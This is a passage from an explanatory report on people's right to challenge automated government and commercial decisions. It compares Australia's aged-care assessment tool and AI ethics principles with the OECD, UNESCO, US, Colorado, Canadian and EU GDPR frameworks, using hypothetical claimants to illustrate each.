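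In its response, the department cited the 2023 trial and the more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to revise the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

EconoTimes notes that the Ombudsman did not check whether the algorithm's results were clinically sound or work out how often they were wrong. The report is therefore no evidence either way about accuracy, but it is strong evidence of secrecy and a lack of human authority, criticisms that would be valid even if the algorithm were right 99% of the time.

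The Ombudsman recommended a law to let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when the tool's outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, without committing to act on it, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

### The Senate bill and the government's exceptions

The Senate had already passed a similar measure on 2 July, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, introduced the bill to give assessors back their override, and the Greens and Pocock co-sponsored it. The bill also needed to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority, and in late October the Ombudsman was still asking for legislation.

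The bill would let qualified assessors overturn the tool's result, require notices to explain how the department had used the tool, and allow anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 to seek a backdated reassessment. The explanation would help Joan decide whether she had a case. The reassessments would help people who missed the 28-day limit because they did not know what had gone wrong.

According to Aged Care Insite, the override would apply where an assessor believes the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority. Assessors could therefore raise a budget but not lower one. That is understandable in a bill meant to protect older people, but it would add to costs without correcting any overpayments, which strengthens the department's concern about limited funds.

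The government has instead made a series of exceptions. On 3 June it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, a fatal condition that can progress quickly, after the tool had repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. Later that month, HelloCare reported changes to how assessors could correct errors. On the morning of the Senate vote, the government promised human intervention in "outlier" cases.

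A tool can work for most people and fail badly for those with a rare disease, so Ruston's comment on these measures, "Either the IAT works, or it doesn't," is too simple. The exception for motor neurone disease still shows the limits of repairing an algorithm one diagnosis at a time. Joan has two common conditions that are manageable separately but difficult together, and there is no pathway for them.

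According to Liao, the escalation process for complex cases lets assessors change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still determines the funding. The process may get more cases a careful second look, but it does not solve Joan's problem if her answers were right the first time. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, whose members help people with complaints, called the process "a sensible approach" but wanted more detail on appeals and a place for independent advocates.

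A review route for exceptional circumstances is due to begin in January 2027. Its usefulness will depend on how "exceptional" is defined. The Ombudsman's proposed test is whether a result is wrong for the person, but this route seems to require the person to be unusual. An 84-year-old with arthritis and dementia is not unusual, so she might not qualify even if her budget fits her needs badly.

The government has also announced an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms and expects to publish the report in the first half of 2027. A Senate committee has been examining Support at Home since November 2025. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Our submission to the Support at Home Senate inquiry* made 19 recommendations and argued that flaws in the program's design undermine its purpose, so even a perfect override would not resolve every complaint about the program.

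### The scheme against Principle 7

Principle 7 of Australia's AI ethics principles applies to "an AI system". Like Nadia's agency, the department could argue that the IAT is ordinary software and so falls outside the principle, but the weights in its regression equations came from data, which weakens that argument. The case for letting Joan challenge the result is the same whether or not the IAT counts as AI.

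The system must also "significantly impact[] a person, community, group or environment", and the aged-care tool clearly does. A difference of one funding level can mean $10,000 a year, and a priority category can mean months without help. The tool has also affected a group by failing to identify urgency in people with motor neurone disease.

Under the principle, there should be "a timely process". Joan has to act within 28 days, but 383 of the 989 requests were still unfinished in early June, and the published figures do not show how long the others took. A new assessment may be no quicker. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for one, and the Australian National Audit Office put the average wait outside hospitals at 53.5 days. If a person's condition changes every month, a correct decision can be out of date by the time they receive it.

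Under the seventh principle, the process should "allow people to challenge" the system. The client or a registered supporter can ask for a review. In its list of questions and answers, the department addresses what happens if the assessor or delegate disagrees with the result, but mentions only a request by the client or supporter. The professional best placed to spot a bad result therefore depends on one of them to request a review.

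Finally, people should be able to challenge the system's "use or outcomes". They can challenge outcomes, and are likely to succeed if an answer was wrong but unlikely to if the formula was wrong. They have no comparable way to challenge its use. Joan cannot ask for a human to set her funding level instead. The independent review will examine the algorithms themselves, but it took an ombudsman, a Senate majority and months of press coverage to secure that review.

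## How other national and international frameworks express the same idea

Australia gave contestability its own principle, and Britain later did much the same with "contestability and redress". Most other frameworks place the idea inside a broader principle on transparency, human oversight, fairness or accountability. The choice of principle could affect what people get, though the frameworks' texts only partly support this. A right to challenge might shrink to a right to information under transparency, become a check by an official under human oversight, or become a duty owed to regulators under accountability.

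### Under transparency

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Under its third principle, on transparency and explainability, anyone who plays an active role in developing or operating an AI system should provide information that lets people the system adversely affects "challenge its output". The principle does not require developers or operators to accept the challenge, appoint a reviewer or reply.

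Nadia's agency could follow it by printing the $1,280 income figure in her refusal letter. She would then know what had gone wrong, but nobody at the agency would have to read her payslip.

The OECD revised its AI Principles in May 2024. The 2019 version referred to challenging a system's "outcome" using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The current version uses "output" instead, and calls for plain information about factors and logic only "where feasible and useful". Australia made the opposite change, from "output" to "outcomes".

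The OECD covers human oversight under a different principle, and since 2024 it has also said that people should be able to override, repair or shut down systems that risk undue harm. These safeguards could stop a dangerous system, but the text gives affected people no way to trigger them.

A more basic problem with treating challenges as a branch of transparency is that some systems are hard to make transparent. Walmsley discusses COMPAS, a program that scores how likely American offenders are to commit another crime. Its owner treats the calculations as trade secrets, and in some cases courts have not let defendants cross-examine the system as they could a human witness. If the right to challenge consists of a right to information, a defendant who is denied the information also loses the right to challenge. Walmsley would build contestability into both the training of such systems and the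 policies for using them.

A framework can put contestability under transparency without limiting the right. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, also put it there in its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Under the Recommendation, people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision affecting their rights and freedoms, and to make submissions to a designated staff member who can "review and correct the decision". Nadia could send her payslip to that person, who could change the result. Australia's Principle 7 does not guarantee either a designated contact or someone who can change the result.

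The 2020 edition of Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework includes the same idea in its guidance on communicating with customers and other stakeholders. It suggests that companies consider letting people ask for a review of decisions that materially affect them, and says it would be reasonable for a human to review fully automated decisions.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, entitles affected people to a meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind an AI system's result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. That provision does not entitle them to a new decision. The country's data protection law provides a stronger right. Since 2024, it has let people refuse some fully automated decisions, with several exceptions.

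### Under human oversight

New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, which government agencies have been signing voluntarily since July 2020, lists contestability under human oversight. Signatories promise to name a contact for public inquiries, explain what part humans play in decisions, and provide a channel for "challenging or appealing" decisions informed by algorithms. The phrase "informed by" is useful because it is broad enough to cover decisions an officer makes with a system's help, which two submitters on Australia's draft had asked for.

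The charter leaves open who staffs the channel and whether they can override the system. Agencies must apply the charter where they rate the risk of unintended harm as high, but its wording is weaker for lower ratings. As with Australia's impact assessment, an agency that trusts its payroll data could rate the risk too low.

In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which sets out five principles and has no legal force. Under the fifth, "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", people should be able to opt out of automated systems where appropriate. They should also have timely access to a person who can fix the problem if a system fails or makes an error, or if they want to "appeal or contest its impacts on you".

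This is a human check that the affected person can start, unlike an officer's approval of Nadia's refusal in a batch of 300. The Blueprint also says the process should not place an unreasonable burden on the public, a condition missing from Principle 7.

A focus on human reviewers can lead people to think that a decision's main flaw is that a computer made it. Robodebt's officers could have reviewed every debt by hand and still made the same error of dividing each person's annual income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income.

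### Under fairness, accountability and remedies

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI addressed contestability in two places in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019. Under fairness, the guidelines say people should be able to "contest and seek effective redress" against decisions by AI systems and by the humans who operate them. The guidelines then set out seven requirements that are more practical, and include redress under one of these, accountability, alongside audits and the reporting of harm.

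The accountability passage calls for accessible mechanisms that provide adequate redress, so its duty is not owed only to regulators. But it applies when an "unjust adverse impact" has occurred. Nadia would first need a way to establish that it was unjust to refuse her, and a developer who read only that passage might not provide one.

Australia seems to have borrowed from this passage. The expert group wrote that knowing redress is possible is key to trust, and that "particular attention should be paid to vulnerable persons or groups". Seven months later, the Australian Government used the first statement with small changes and the second word for word in its explanation of Principle 7. It left out the call for adequate redress, which may be why it promises no remedy.

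The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights is a treaty that requires the states that join it to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems. This duty applies only so far as their other international obligations already require remedies. People must have enough information to contest a decision that a system made or substantially informed and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself. They must also be able to complain to a competent authority.

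Like Principle 7, the convention covers both the use of a system and its results, but it has a higher threshold. A government could argue that the refusal Nadia received was a clerical mistake and not a violation of her human rights.

Brazil's 2018 data protection law lets people request a review of decisions that rely solely on automated processing and affect their interests, much as Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation does. The original text provided for review "by a natural person". The government removed those words before the law took effect, and in 2019 the president vetoed an attempt by Congress to restore a human reviewer. An organisation can therefore argue that a second computer program may conduct the review, even though that program could repeat the original decision if it used the same data.

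### The wording side by side

| Framework | Words used | Where the idea sits | Who may challenge | Trigger | Who must respond | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Government, 2019 | "challenge the use or outcomes" | Its own principle | "People" | Significant impact on a person, community, group or environment | Not stated | No |
| OECD, revised 2024 | "challenge its output" | Transparency | People adversely affected | An adverse effect | Those who develop or operate the system, but only with information | No |
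| UNESCO, 2021 | "review and correct the decision" | Transparency | Individuals | A decision affecting rights and freedoms | A designated staff member | No |
| Singapore, 2020 | Request a review | Communication with stakeholders | Individuals | A material effect | The company | No |
| South Korea, 2026 | Receive an explanation | General principles of the AI Basic Act | Affected people, who may ask for reasons only | An AI result that affects them | Not stated | Yes |
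| New Zealand, 2020 | "challenging or appealing" | Human oversight | Not stated | A decision informed by an algorithm, mainly where risk is high | The agency that signed | No |
| US Blueprint, 2022 | "appeal or contest its impacts on you" | Human alternatives | The person affected | A failure, an error or a wish to contest | A person who can remedy the problem | No |
| EU expert group, 2019 | "contest and seek effective redress" | Fairness, with redress under accountability | People affected | A decision by a system or its operators | The organisation accountable for the decision | No |
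| Council of Europe, 2024 | "contest the decision(s)" | Remedies | Affected people | Potential significant effect on human rights | The state, which must provide for complaints | Yes, for states that ratify |
| Brazil, 2018 | Request a review | Data protection rights | The person the data describes | A solely automated decision that affects their interests | The organisation controlling the data | Yes |

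The heading under which a framework places contestability is a poor guide to what people get. UNESCO and the OECD both place it under transparency, but UNESCO offers a reviewer and the OECD offers information. The verbs are a better guide, because an organisation can "provide information" without changing its decision, but it cannot "review and correct" a decision without changing it.

Binding texts tend to be narrower than voluntary ones. Brazil's law excludes decisions in which a human took part, and South Korea's AI Act provides only for an explanation. Governments may promise more when their promises can't be enforced. Canada's directive, which requires federal departments to offer recourse, is a partial exception.

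The provisions in the table describe a challenge in ten ways, but none sets a deadline in days for answering one, so a reader cannot tell from them when an organisation has taken too long.

### How often guidelines mention it

In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena sorted the principles in 84 documents into 11 groups. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents (87%) and justice and fairness in 68 (81%). They treated appeals, redress and remedy as part of justice. Lyons and colleagues used this review for their figure of at least 15 documents (18%) on contestability, redress or remedy.

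*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) reviewed 36 prominent documents. About eight (22%) included an ability to appeal, and about four (11%) included a remedy for automated decisions. The review classed both principles under accountability, a theme that 97% of the documents covered. Most documents therefore supported accountability without saying that people affected by AI systems should be able to appeal decisions or obtain a remedy.

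The two samples overlap and neither was random, so these figures describe influential documents from the late 2010s rather than government policy today. The counts also depend on judgment. A researcher could reasonably classify the OECD principle as a right to challenge, because it uses the word "challenge", or as a duty to inform.

A larger 2023 review by Corrêa and colleagues grouped the contents of 200 guidelines under 17 principles. Transparency again came first, appearing in more than 80% of the guidelines. Contestability was not one of the 17, so the results do not show how many guidelines included it. Its omission may reflect how the researchers grouped similar ideas as much as what the guidelines contained.

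### What became of the American federal principle

The Blueprint was not binding, but in March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, made parts of it mandatory for those agencies. Memorandum M-24-10 covered AI that served as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights. Agencies had to notify people negatively affected by such a system. Where practicable, they also had to offer timely human consideration and a possible remedy to anyone who wanted to contest the result, and in some cases a way to opt out.

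In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which dropped much of the earlier language about rights but kept appeals. For "high-impact" AI, agencies must give affected people access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. Agencies had a year to adopt this and the other minimum practices, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

The appeal duty survived under an administration hostile to much of its predecessor's AI policy, which suggests that the idea has some support across parties. But the new list of minimum practices contains no separate duty to notify people of a negative decision, and no opt-out. Nadia could have a right to appeal and never learn that an AI system was involved. The memorandum also binds only federal agencies, while the states run many American benefit programs.

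### Colorado's appeal duty

Colorado went further than the federal government by writing an appeal into a statute that covers private companies. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. If a decision went against someone, the organisation using the system had to state the principal reasons and let the person correct wrong data. It also had to offer an appeal, with human review "if technically feasible", unless an appeal was not in the person's best interest, for example because delay could endanger their life.

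Nobody ever used this right because the law was replaced before it took effect. The legislature had postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026, according to the National Law Review, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as the new law is called, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

Suppose a Colorado bank refuses Nadia a loan because its software counted one of her wage payments twice. Under the new act, the bank must tell her within 30 days, in plain language, what it decided and what part the software played. It must also explain her rights. She can then ask how to correct the payroll data and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration" of the refusal.

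The act defines that review unusually well. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and not default to the system's output. An officer who only ran the software again would not meet these requirements. The act also covers software that follows fixed rules, so the bank could not avoid its obligations by saying that its income check was not AI.

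But the bank only has to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable". This replaces the old condition, technical feasibility, which was easy to meet because a person can nearly always look at a file. Because the new condition depends on cost, a bank might say that an hour of an employee's time costs too much for a $500 loan, and small loans are often the ones that poorer people need. The new act also no longer expressly requires the bank to state its principal reasons.

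The right to correct data does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores. If the bank had refused Nadia because a model gave her a poor credit score, she could ask for a review but could not demand a correction of the score. The act does not cover activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, or most decisions by hospitals and other organisations subject to federal health privacy law.

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that they apply only where a system substantially replaces human judgment, while Colorado's act also covers systems that guide or assist it. Where California's rules apply, they go further than Colorado's. Subject to some exceptions, a business must let people either opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, and there is no general exception for reviews that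 would be commercially unreasonable.

Much in Colorado depends on the detailed rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. The office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page dates the first draft to 11 August 2026. According to the law firm Seyfarth, that draft would require a reviewer who, where feasible, is independent of the original decision-maker and can work without the system's help. It would also presume that review is commercially reasonable in some cases. That presumption could matter more to Nadia than anything in the definition, because the bank would have to explain why it should not look at her payslip.

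The office circulated a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least another twelve months before the duties apply. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups argued that deployers could use parts of the draft to evade responsibility.

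Both sides have reason to worry about enforcement. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so Nadia cannot sue under it if the bank ignores her request. Until 2030, the bank will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before facing legal action. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year and assumed it would need less than half of one extra employee. The office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. Crenshaw objects that this statement does not bind the office, but it is worse for Nadia, because one unanswered request about a loan is unlikely to qualify.

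The concern about accountability applies to Colorado's law. It entitles the affected person to a review, but in practice the organisation is accountable only to a regulator.

Enforcement of Colorado's new act may be delayed. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the law in court, and the legal news site LawFuel reports that a pause on enforcement covers both the old act and the new one. xAI must file its request to block the law within 28 days of the final rules, and the pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on that request. If Colorado finished its rules on 31 December 2026 and xAI used all 28 days, enforcement could not begin before 11 February 2027, even if the court ruled on the day of filing.

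## Canada's directive, which binds federal departments to offer recourse

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to offer appeals. Colorado put a similar duty in a statute. The directive is not a law, but departments must follow it. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that controls federal spending, issued it under the Financial Administration Act. Jane Philpott, then the board's president, launched the directive on 4 March 2019, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019).

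In *Directive*, Mabkhout (2026) traces the idea to a 2017 paper by Michael Karlin, an official at the secretariat, who proposed seven principles for the government's use of AI. Karlin began drafting the directive that October and it took effect in April 2019, so Canada went from a list of principles to numbered duties in less than two years. The directive became mandatory for new systems a year after taking effect and has changed several times since, most recently in 2025.

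### Which systems fall under the directive

The directive applies to any system that makes an administrative decision or contributes to one at any stage, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. An administrative decision is one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive covers systems that do not use AI, and it still applies when an officer makes the final decision.

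If Nadia claimed a federal benefit in Canada, the directive would cover a program that recommended refusing her claim. It would also cover one that put her in a slow queue because it classified her claim as complex. It is doubtful whether that second case would count under Australia's impact assessment tool.

Her original problem is harder to classify. The guide excludes systems that only automate calculations or apply straightforward criteria from legislation, such as a minimum age of 18. Software that adds up Nadia's pay and compares it with a legal limit of $1,000 arguably fits that exclusion. But the guide also lists data matching as an example of a covered activity when the software presents the results to an officer. Nadia's department could argue that no officer saw the match and that the program exercised no judgment, so the department had no duties under the directive.

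Software can apply a simple rule correctly and still reach the wrong result if the data is bad, as with Nadia's duplicated payment. The exclusion would make sense if misapplying the rule were the only risk.

### Which duties grow with the impact level

Every covered system receives an impact level from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact). The table is based on the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

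| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that software is involved | None | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | Notice, plus a published description of the system | As for Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation published online | Explanation to the person with any refusal of a benefit or service | As for Level II | As for Level II |
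| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | As for Level III |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top official | Treasury Board |
| Recourse | Any available route | Any available route | Any available route | Any available route |

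Mabkhout confirms that the 2025 version still requires a human to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV, and objects that this does nothing about automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a computer. An officer who approved Nadia's refusal in a batch of 300 would meet the requirement.

The duty to offer recourse is modest and is the same at every impact level. In the 2023 text, departments must provide people with "any applicable recourse options that are available to them". Mabkhout describes the 2025 clause in much the same terms. If a statute lets Nadia appeal to a tribunal, the department must tell her so. If no statute does, the words "applicable" and "available" suggest that the department need not create an appeal.

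The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a stronger clause, which would have required departments to ensure that recourse options are "timely, effective, and easy to access". The 2025 version of the directive adopted some of the draft's other changes, such as testing systems for breaches of human rights, but Mabkhout's summary of the recourse clause includes none of these three conditions.

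The draft would also have extended notice to Level I and required departments to record complaints and human overrides and use them to find and correct faults. That would help the other people affected by the payroll error, because the department would have to look for a pattern in the complaints.

### How a department works out the level

Departments determine a system's impact level with the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. They complete it at the start of the design phase and again before putting the system into use, and they must publish the final results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, explains the scoring.

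The first 65 questions measure risk in six areas, including how reversible the decision is, whether the algorithm can explain its outputs and whether the system uses personal information. The answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169.

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask what the department has done to reduce the risks. These cover consultations, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes the recourse process. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. It then divides the result by 169 to find the level:

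- Level I: 0% to 25%
- Level II: 26% to 50%
- Level III: 51% to 75%
- Level IV: 76% to 100%

Suppose Nadia's department builds a machine-learning system that recommends whether to grant or refuse each claim, and scores it as follows.

| Risk area | Maximum | Department's score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13 |
| System | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 52 | 26 |
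| Data | 55 | 27 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 93 |

The department also earns 61 of 77 mitigation points, or 79.2%, which is just short of the threshold, so the score stays at 93. Dividing 93 by 169 gives 55%, which is Level III. Under the 2023 table, the department's top official would have to approve the system, and an officer would have to make the final decision on Nadia's claim.

With one more mitigation point, the department would reach 80.5% and qualify for the deduction. The score would fall to 79.05, or 46.8% of the maximum. That is Level II, so the department could let the system refuse Nadia without any officer looking at her file. It would still have to give her notice, an explanation and whatever recourse already exists.

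The same drop from Level III to Level II would happen at any raw score from 87 to 99. The extra point might come from better consultation records, which would not make the system's recommendations more accurate. Rewarding departments for safeguards is reasonable, but it seems odd that a good score for safeguards can remove the requirement for one of the most important, a human decision. A department can also miss up to 15 mitigation points and still get the deduction, even if it loses some of them for a weak answer about recourse.

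The instructions for uncertain answers are a more serious flaw. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it means that a department can lower its impact level by knowing less about its own system. On Australia's own form, officials who are unsure must choose the higher rating.

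### A published assessment and what it offers claimants

One published assessment covers a machine-learning model used to manage work on Employment Insurance, Canada's federal unemployment benefit. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the model a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The department received no deduction, so the current score is also 30, and the system is at Level I. The percentages above do not apply here because the department used an older questionnaire. The World Privacy Forum (2024) notes that the secretariat's staff call the assessment tool a work in progress and have revised its scoring over time.

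According to the assessment, if a client asks about their file, officers recalculate the benefit. This could be quite useful to the client, since the officer may find an error that the model missed. This procedure is also more concrete than the directive's clause on recourse.

But the claimant has to ask first. The assessment lists the notice requirement for this system as "None", in line with the rules for Level I. A claimant who doesn't know that a model sorted the files has less reason to ask, and may assume that an officer has already considered their case.

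Level I may still be the right rating for a tool that only sorts work. But the directive's published form gives outsiders a chance to question that rating, an opportunity that Australia's Principle 7 does not give them.

### How well departments have complied

Departments have published few of these forms. Mabkhout found 32 on the government's open data portal in 2026, although the assessment has been mandatory since the first version of the directive. By comparison, the government's first public register of AI systems, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems across 42 institutions.

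The share of systems needing assessment that departments have actually assessed could be higher or lower than 8%. Some of the 409 registered systems are still in development, and many have nothing to do with administrative decisions. The register may also omit simple automated systems that the directive covers. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports that 86% of the registered systems are for internal use, but these may still fall under the directive, because a tool that only officers use can help them refuse a claim. Mabkhout reasonably concludes that the directive's effects have been fairly limited so far. Measuring compliance properly would require checking each system in the register to decide whether the directive covers it.

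Das and colleagues also compared the register's descriptions of the systems with a framework that covers human discretion and bureaucratic processes as well as algorithms. The entries contain a good deal about technical capabilities but little about the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty involved in using the systems. The researchers conclude that such registers risk offering "visibility without contestability".

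This seems to me a fair criticism of the register. If Nadia found her department's system there, she could learn who developed it and what data it uses, but she would also need to know what officers do with its output and how to object. However, the researchers studied the entries, not the systems in use, so their findings do not show how often people succeed in challenging a decision.

The government's own reviews have improved the directive in some ways. In slides for the third review, the Government of Canada noted that the directive's focus on external services left out decisions about federal employees, and that reviewing it every six months caused practical problems. The directive now covers employees and is reviewed every two years. Departments previously only had to post notices on websites. Since 2023, as a result of the third review, they have had to give notice through every channel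 they use to deliver the service, including mail and telephone, which matters to claimants who apply on paper.

Mabkhout points out that the directive itself does not provide for public consultation. The secretariat has surveyed stakeholders about proposed changes, but people who have lost a benefit are probably less likely to answer such a survey than the departments and experts who work with these systems.

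### What happens to a department that does not comply

The 2023 text allows the Treasury Board to impose any measure it considers appropriate, within the limits of the Financial Administration Act. The most powerful measures probably involve departments' funding, which the board must approve. Mabkhout expects that in practice only the senior official in charge of the program would be held responsible, and only if the government chose to act.

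Nadia has no comparable power. If her department never told her that software was involved, she probably could not sue over that, because Canadian courts generally treat directives as internal administrative rules that give outsiders no rights. She could still ask a court to review the refusal. Departments can seek an exception from a federal review board if they explain why they cannot meet a requirement.

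### What the directive adds to existing rights

The clause on recourse mostly restates rights that people already have. It creates no new tribunal, deadline or remedy, and does not require a department to repay Nadia if she wins.

The directive adds more to the earlier stages of a challenge than to the later ones, by requiring notice, an explanation with each refusal and, at the higher impact levels, a human decision. Anyone can read the published assessment, including an advocate who wants to challenge the whole system.

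Departments that use a supplier's proprietary software must also keep the right to access and test it for purposes such as audits and court proceedings, and may authorise outsiders to access and test it. This could stop a supplier from withholding evidence as a trade secret, as the owner of COMPAS has done in the United States. But the right belongs to the government, so Nadia's lawyer would still have to persuade the department or a court to use it.

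### Who and what the directive leaves out

The directive covers about 97 federal institutions. It does not bind provincial governments, which run social assistance, or private companies, so it would not help Nadia if a bank refused her a loan. Companies that sell software to the government may still have to meet its conditions.

Some federal bodies are exempt because of the laws that established them. The most important is the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays benefits to families. The directive also excludes the Canadian Armed Forces and national security systems, though the government encourages departments to apply as much of it as they safely can to those systems.

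Systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020 are exempt unless a department has significantly modified them since. A department can install security patches on an exempt system, move it to the cloud or retrain its model without bringing it under the directive, provided the retraining does not significantly change how it works. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply. That date presumably applies to systems already under the directive that had to meet the 2025 changes, since the scope guide still excludes older, unmodified ones.

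## The legal right to contest in European Union and British law

People in the European Union (EU) have a right to contest automated decisions that they can enforce in court, against companies as well as governments. In Canada, by contrast, a claimant probably cannot sue a department for breaching the directive on automated decisions. The EU right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22(3) lets people obtain "human intervention", express their point of view and "contest the decision". Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it with looser rules in February 2026.

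### Which decisions Article 22 covers

Article 22 begins by banning organisations from making a decision about a person "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it.

Scholars long disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR was a ban or only a right that people had to invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) point out in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that the answer has far-reaching consequences for both sides. If it were only a right, a bank could automate every loan decision until a customer objected. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question in 2023 by treating it as a ban.

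Suppose Nadia lives in Germany and a bank's software refuses her a loan of €2,000 without anyone at the bank taking part. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. The bank would probably rely on the contract exception, so it would have to let her contest the refusal.

If a bank employee had studied Nadia's file and then followed the software's recommendation, Article 22 would not apply, even if the employee had missed an obvious mistake. Approving the recommendation without considering the file is not enough to avoid the rules. *Meaningful human involvement*, from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), confirms that this was already true under the old British version of Article 22. But Nadia cannot tell from a refusal letter whether the employee studied her file.

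Decisions with minor effects also fall outside Article 22. If the software had approved Nadia's loan but put her in a slow payment queue, the bank could argue that a week's delay was not significant.

Article 22(3) covers only the contract and consent exceptions. The third exception is for decisions that a law authorises, such as many benefit decisions. Article 22 requires the authorising law to contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but does not list them. The CJEU has since held that these measures must include at least human intervention and a chance to challenge the decision. If a German benefits agency refused Nadia under a law with no such measures, she could argue that the law itself breached the GDPR.

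Article 22 is narrower than Australia's Principle 7 because it protects only individuals whose personal data an organisation processes. A residents' group could not use it to dispute a system that allocates river water. But Article 22 is also wider, because it covers any automated processing, so a bank could not avoid it by arguing that its software is too simple to be AI.

### SCHUFA and the missing decision-maker

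The CJEU interpreted Article 22 for the first time in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency. SCHUFA predicts how likely people are to repay their debts by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and sells the resulting scores to lenders.

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection regulator in October 2018, lost, and appealed to a court in Wiesbaden.

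The Wiesbaden court saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision under Article 22, OQ could not get the reasons from either of them, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, denied making a decision.

The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that the score itself is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract, according to the law firm Michalsons. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that credit agencies therefore have their own duties under Article 22.

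Suppose Nadia's bank has an employee sign every refusal, but the employee almost always follows the agency's score. After SCHUFA, she can take her challenge to the agency. If the employee had given real weight to her payslips and rent record as well, the score might not count as a decision. Nadia would find it hard to prove how much the bank relied on the score, because the bank holds that information.

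Winning against the agency may not get her the loan either. The agency can correct her score, but the ruling does not require the bank to reopen her application. She would probably have to apply again.

The CJEU also left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring. An agency usually has no contract with the people it scores and has not asked for their consent, so it depends on the exception for decisions authorised by law. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law gave this authorisation, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

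The ruling may apply well beyond credit. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner pointed out that organisations often use AI in a similar way, to prepare decisions that people then make, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. Article 22 might therefore apply to an employer that interviews only the applicants an AI system ranks highest, even if a manager makes the final choice.

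### Dun & Bradstreet and the €10 phone contract

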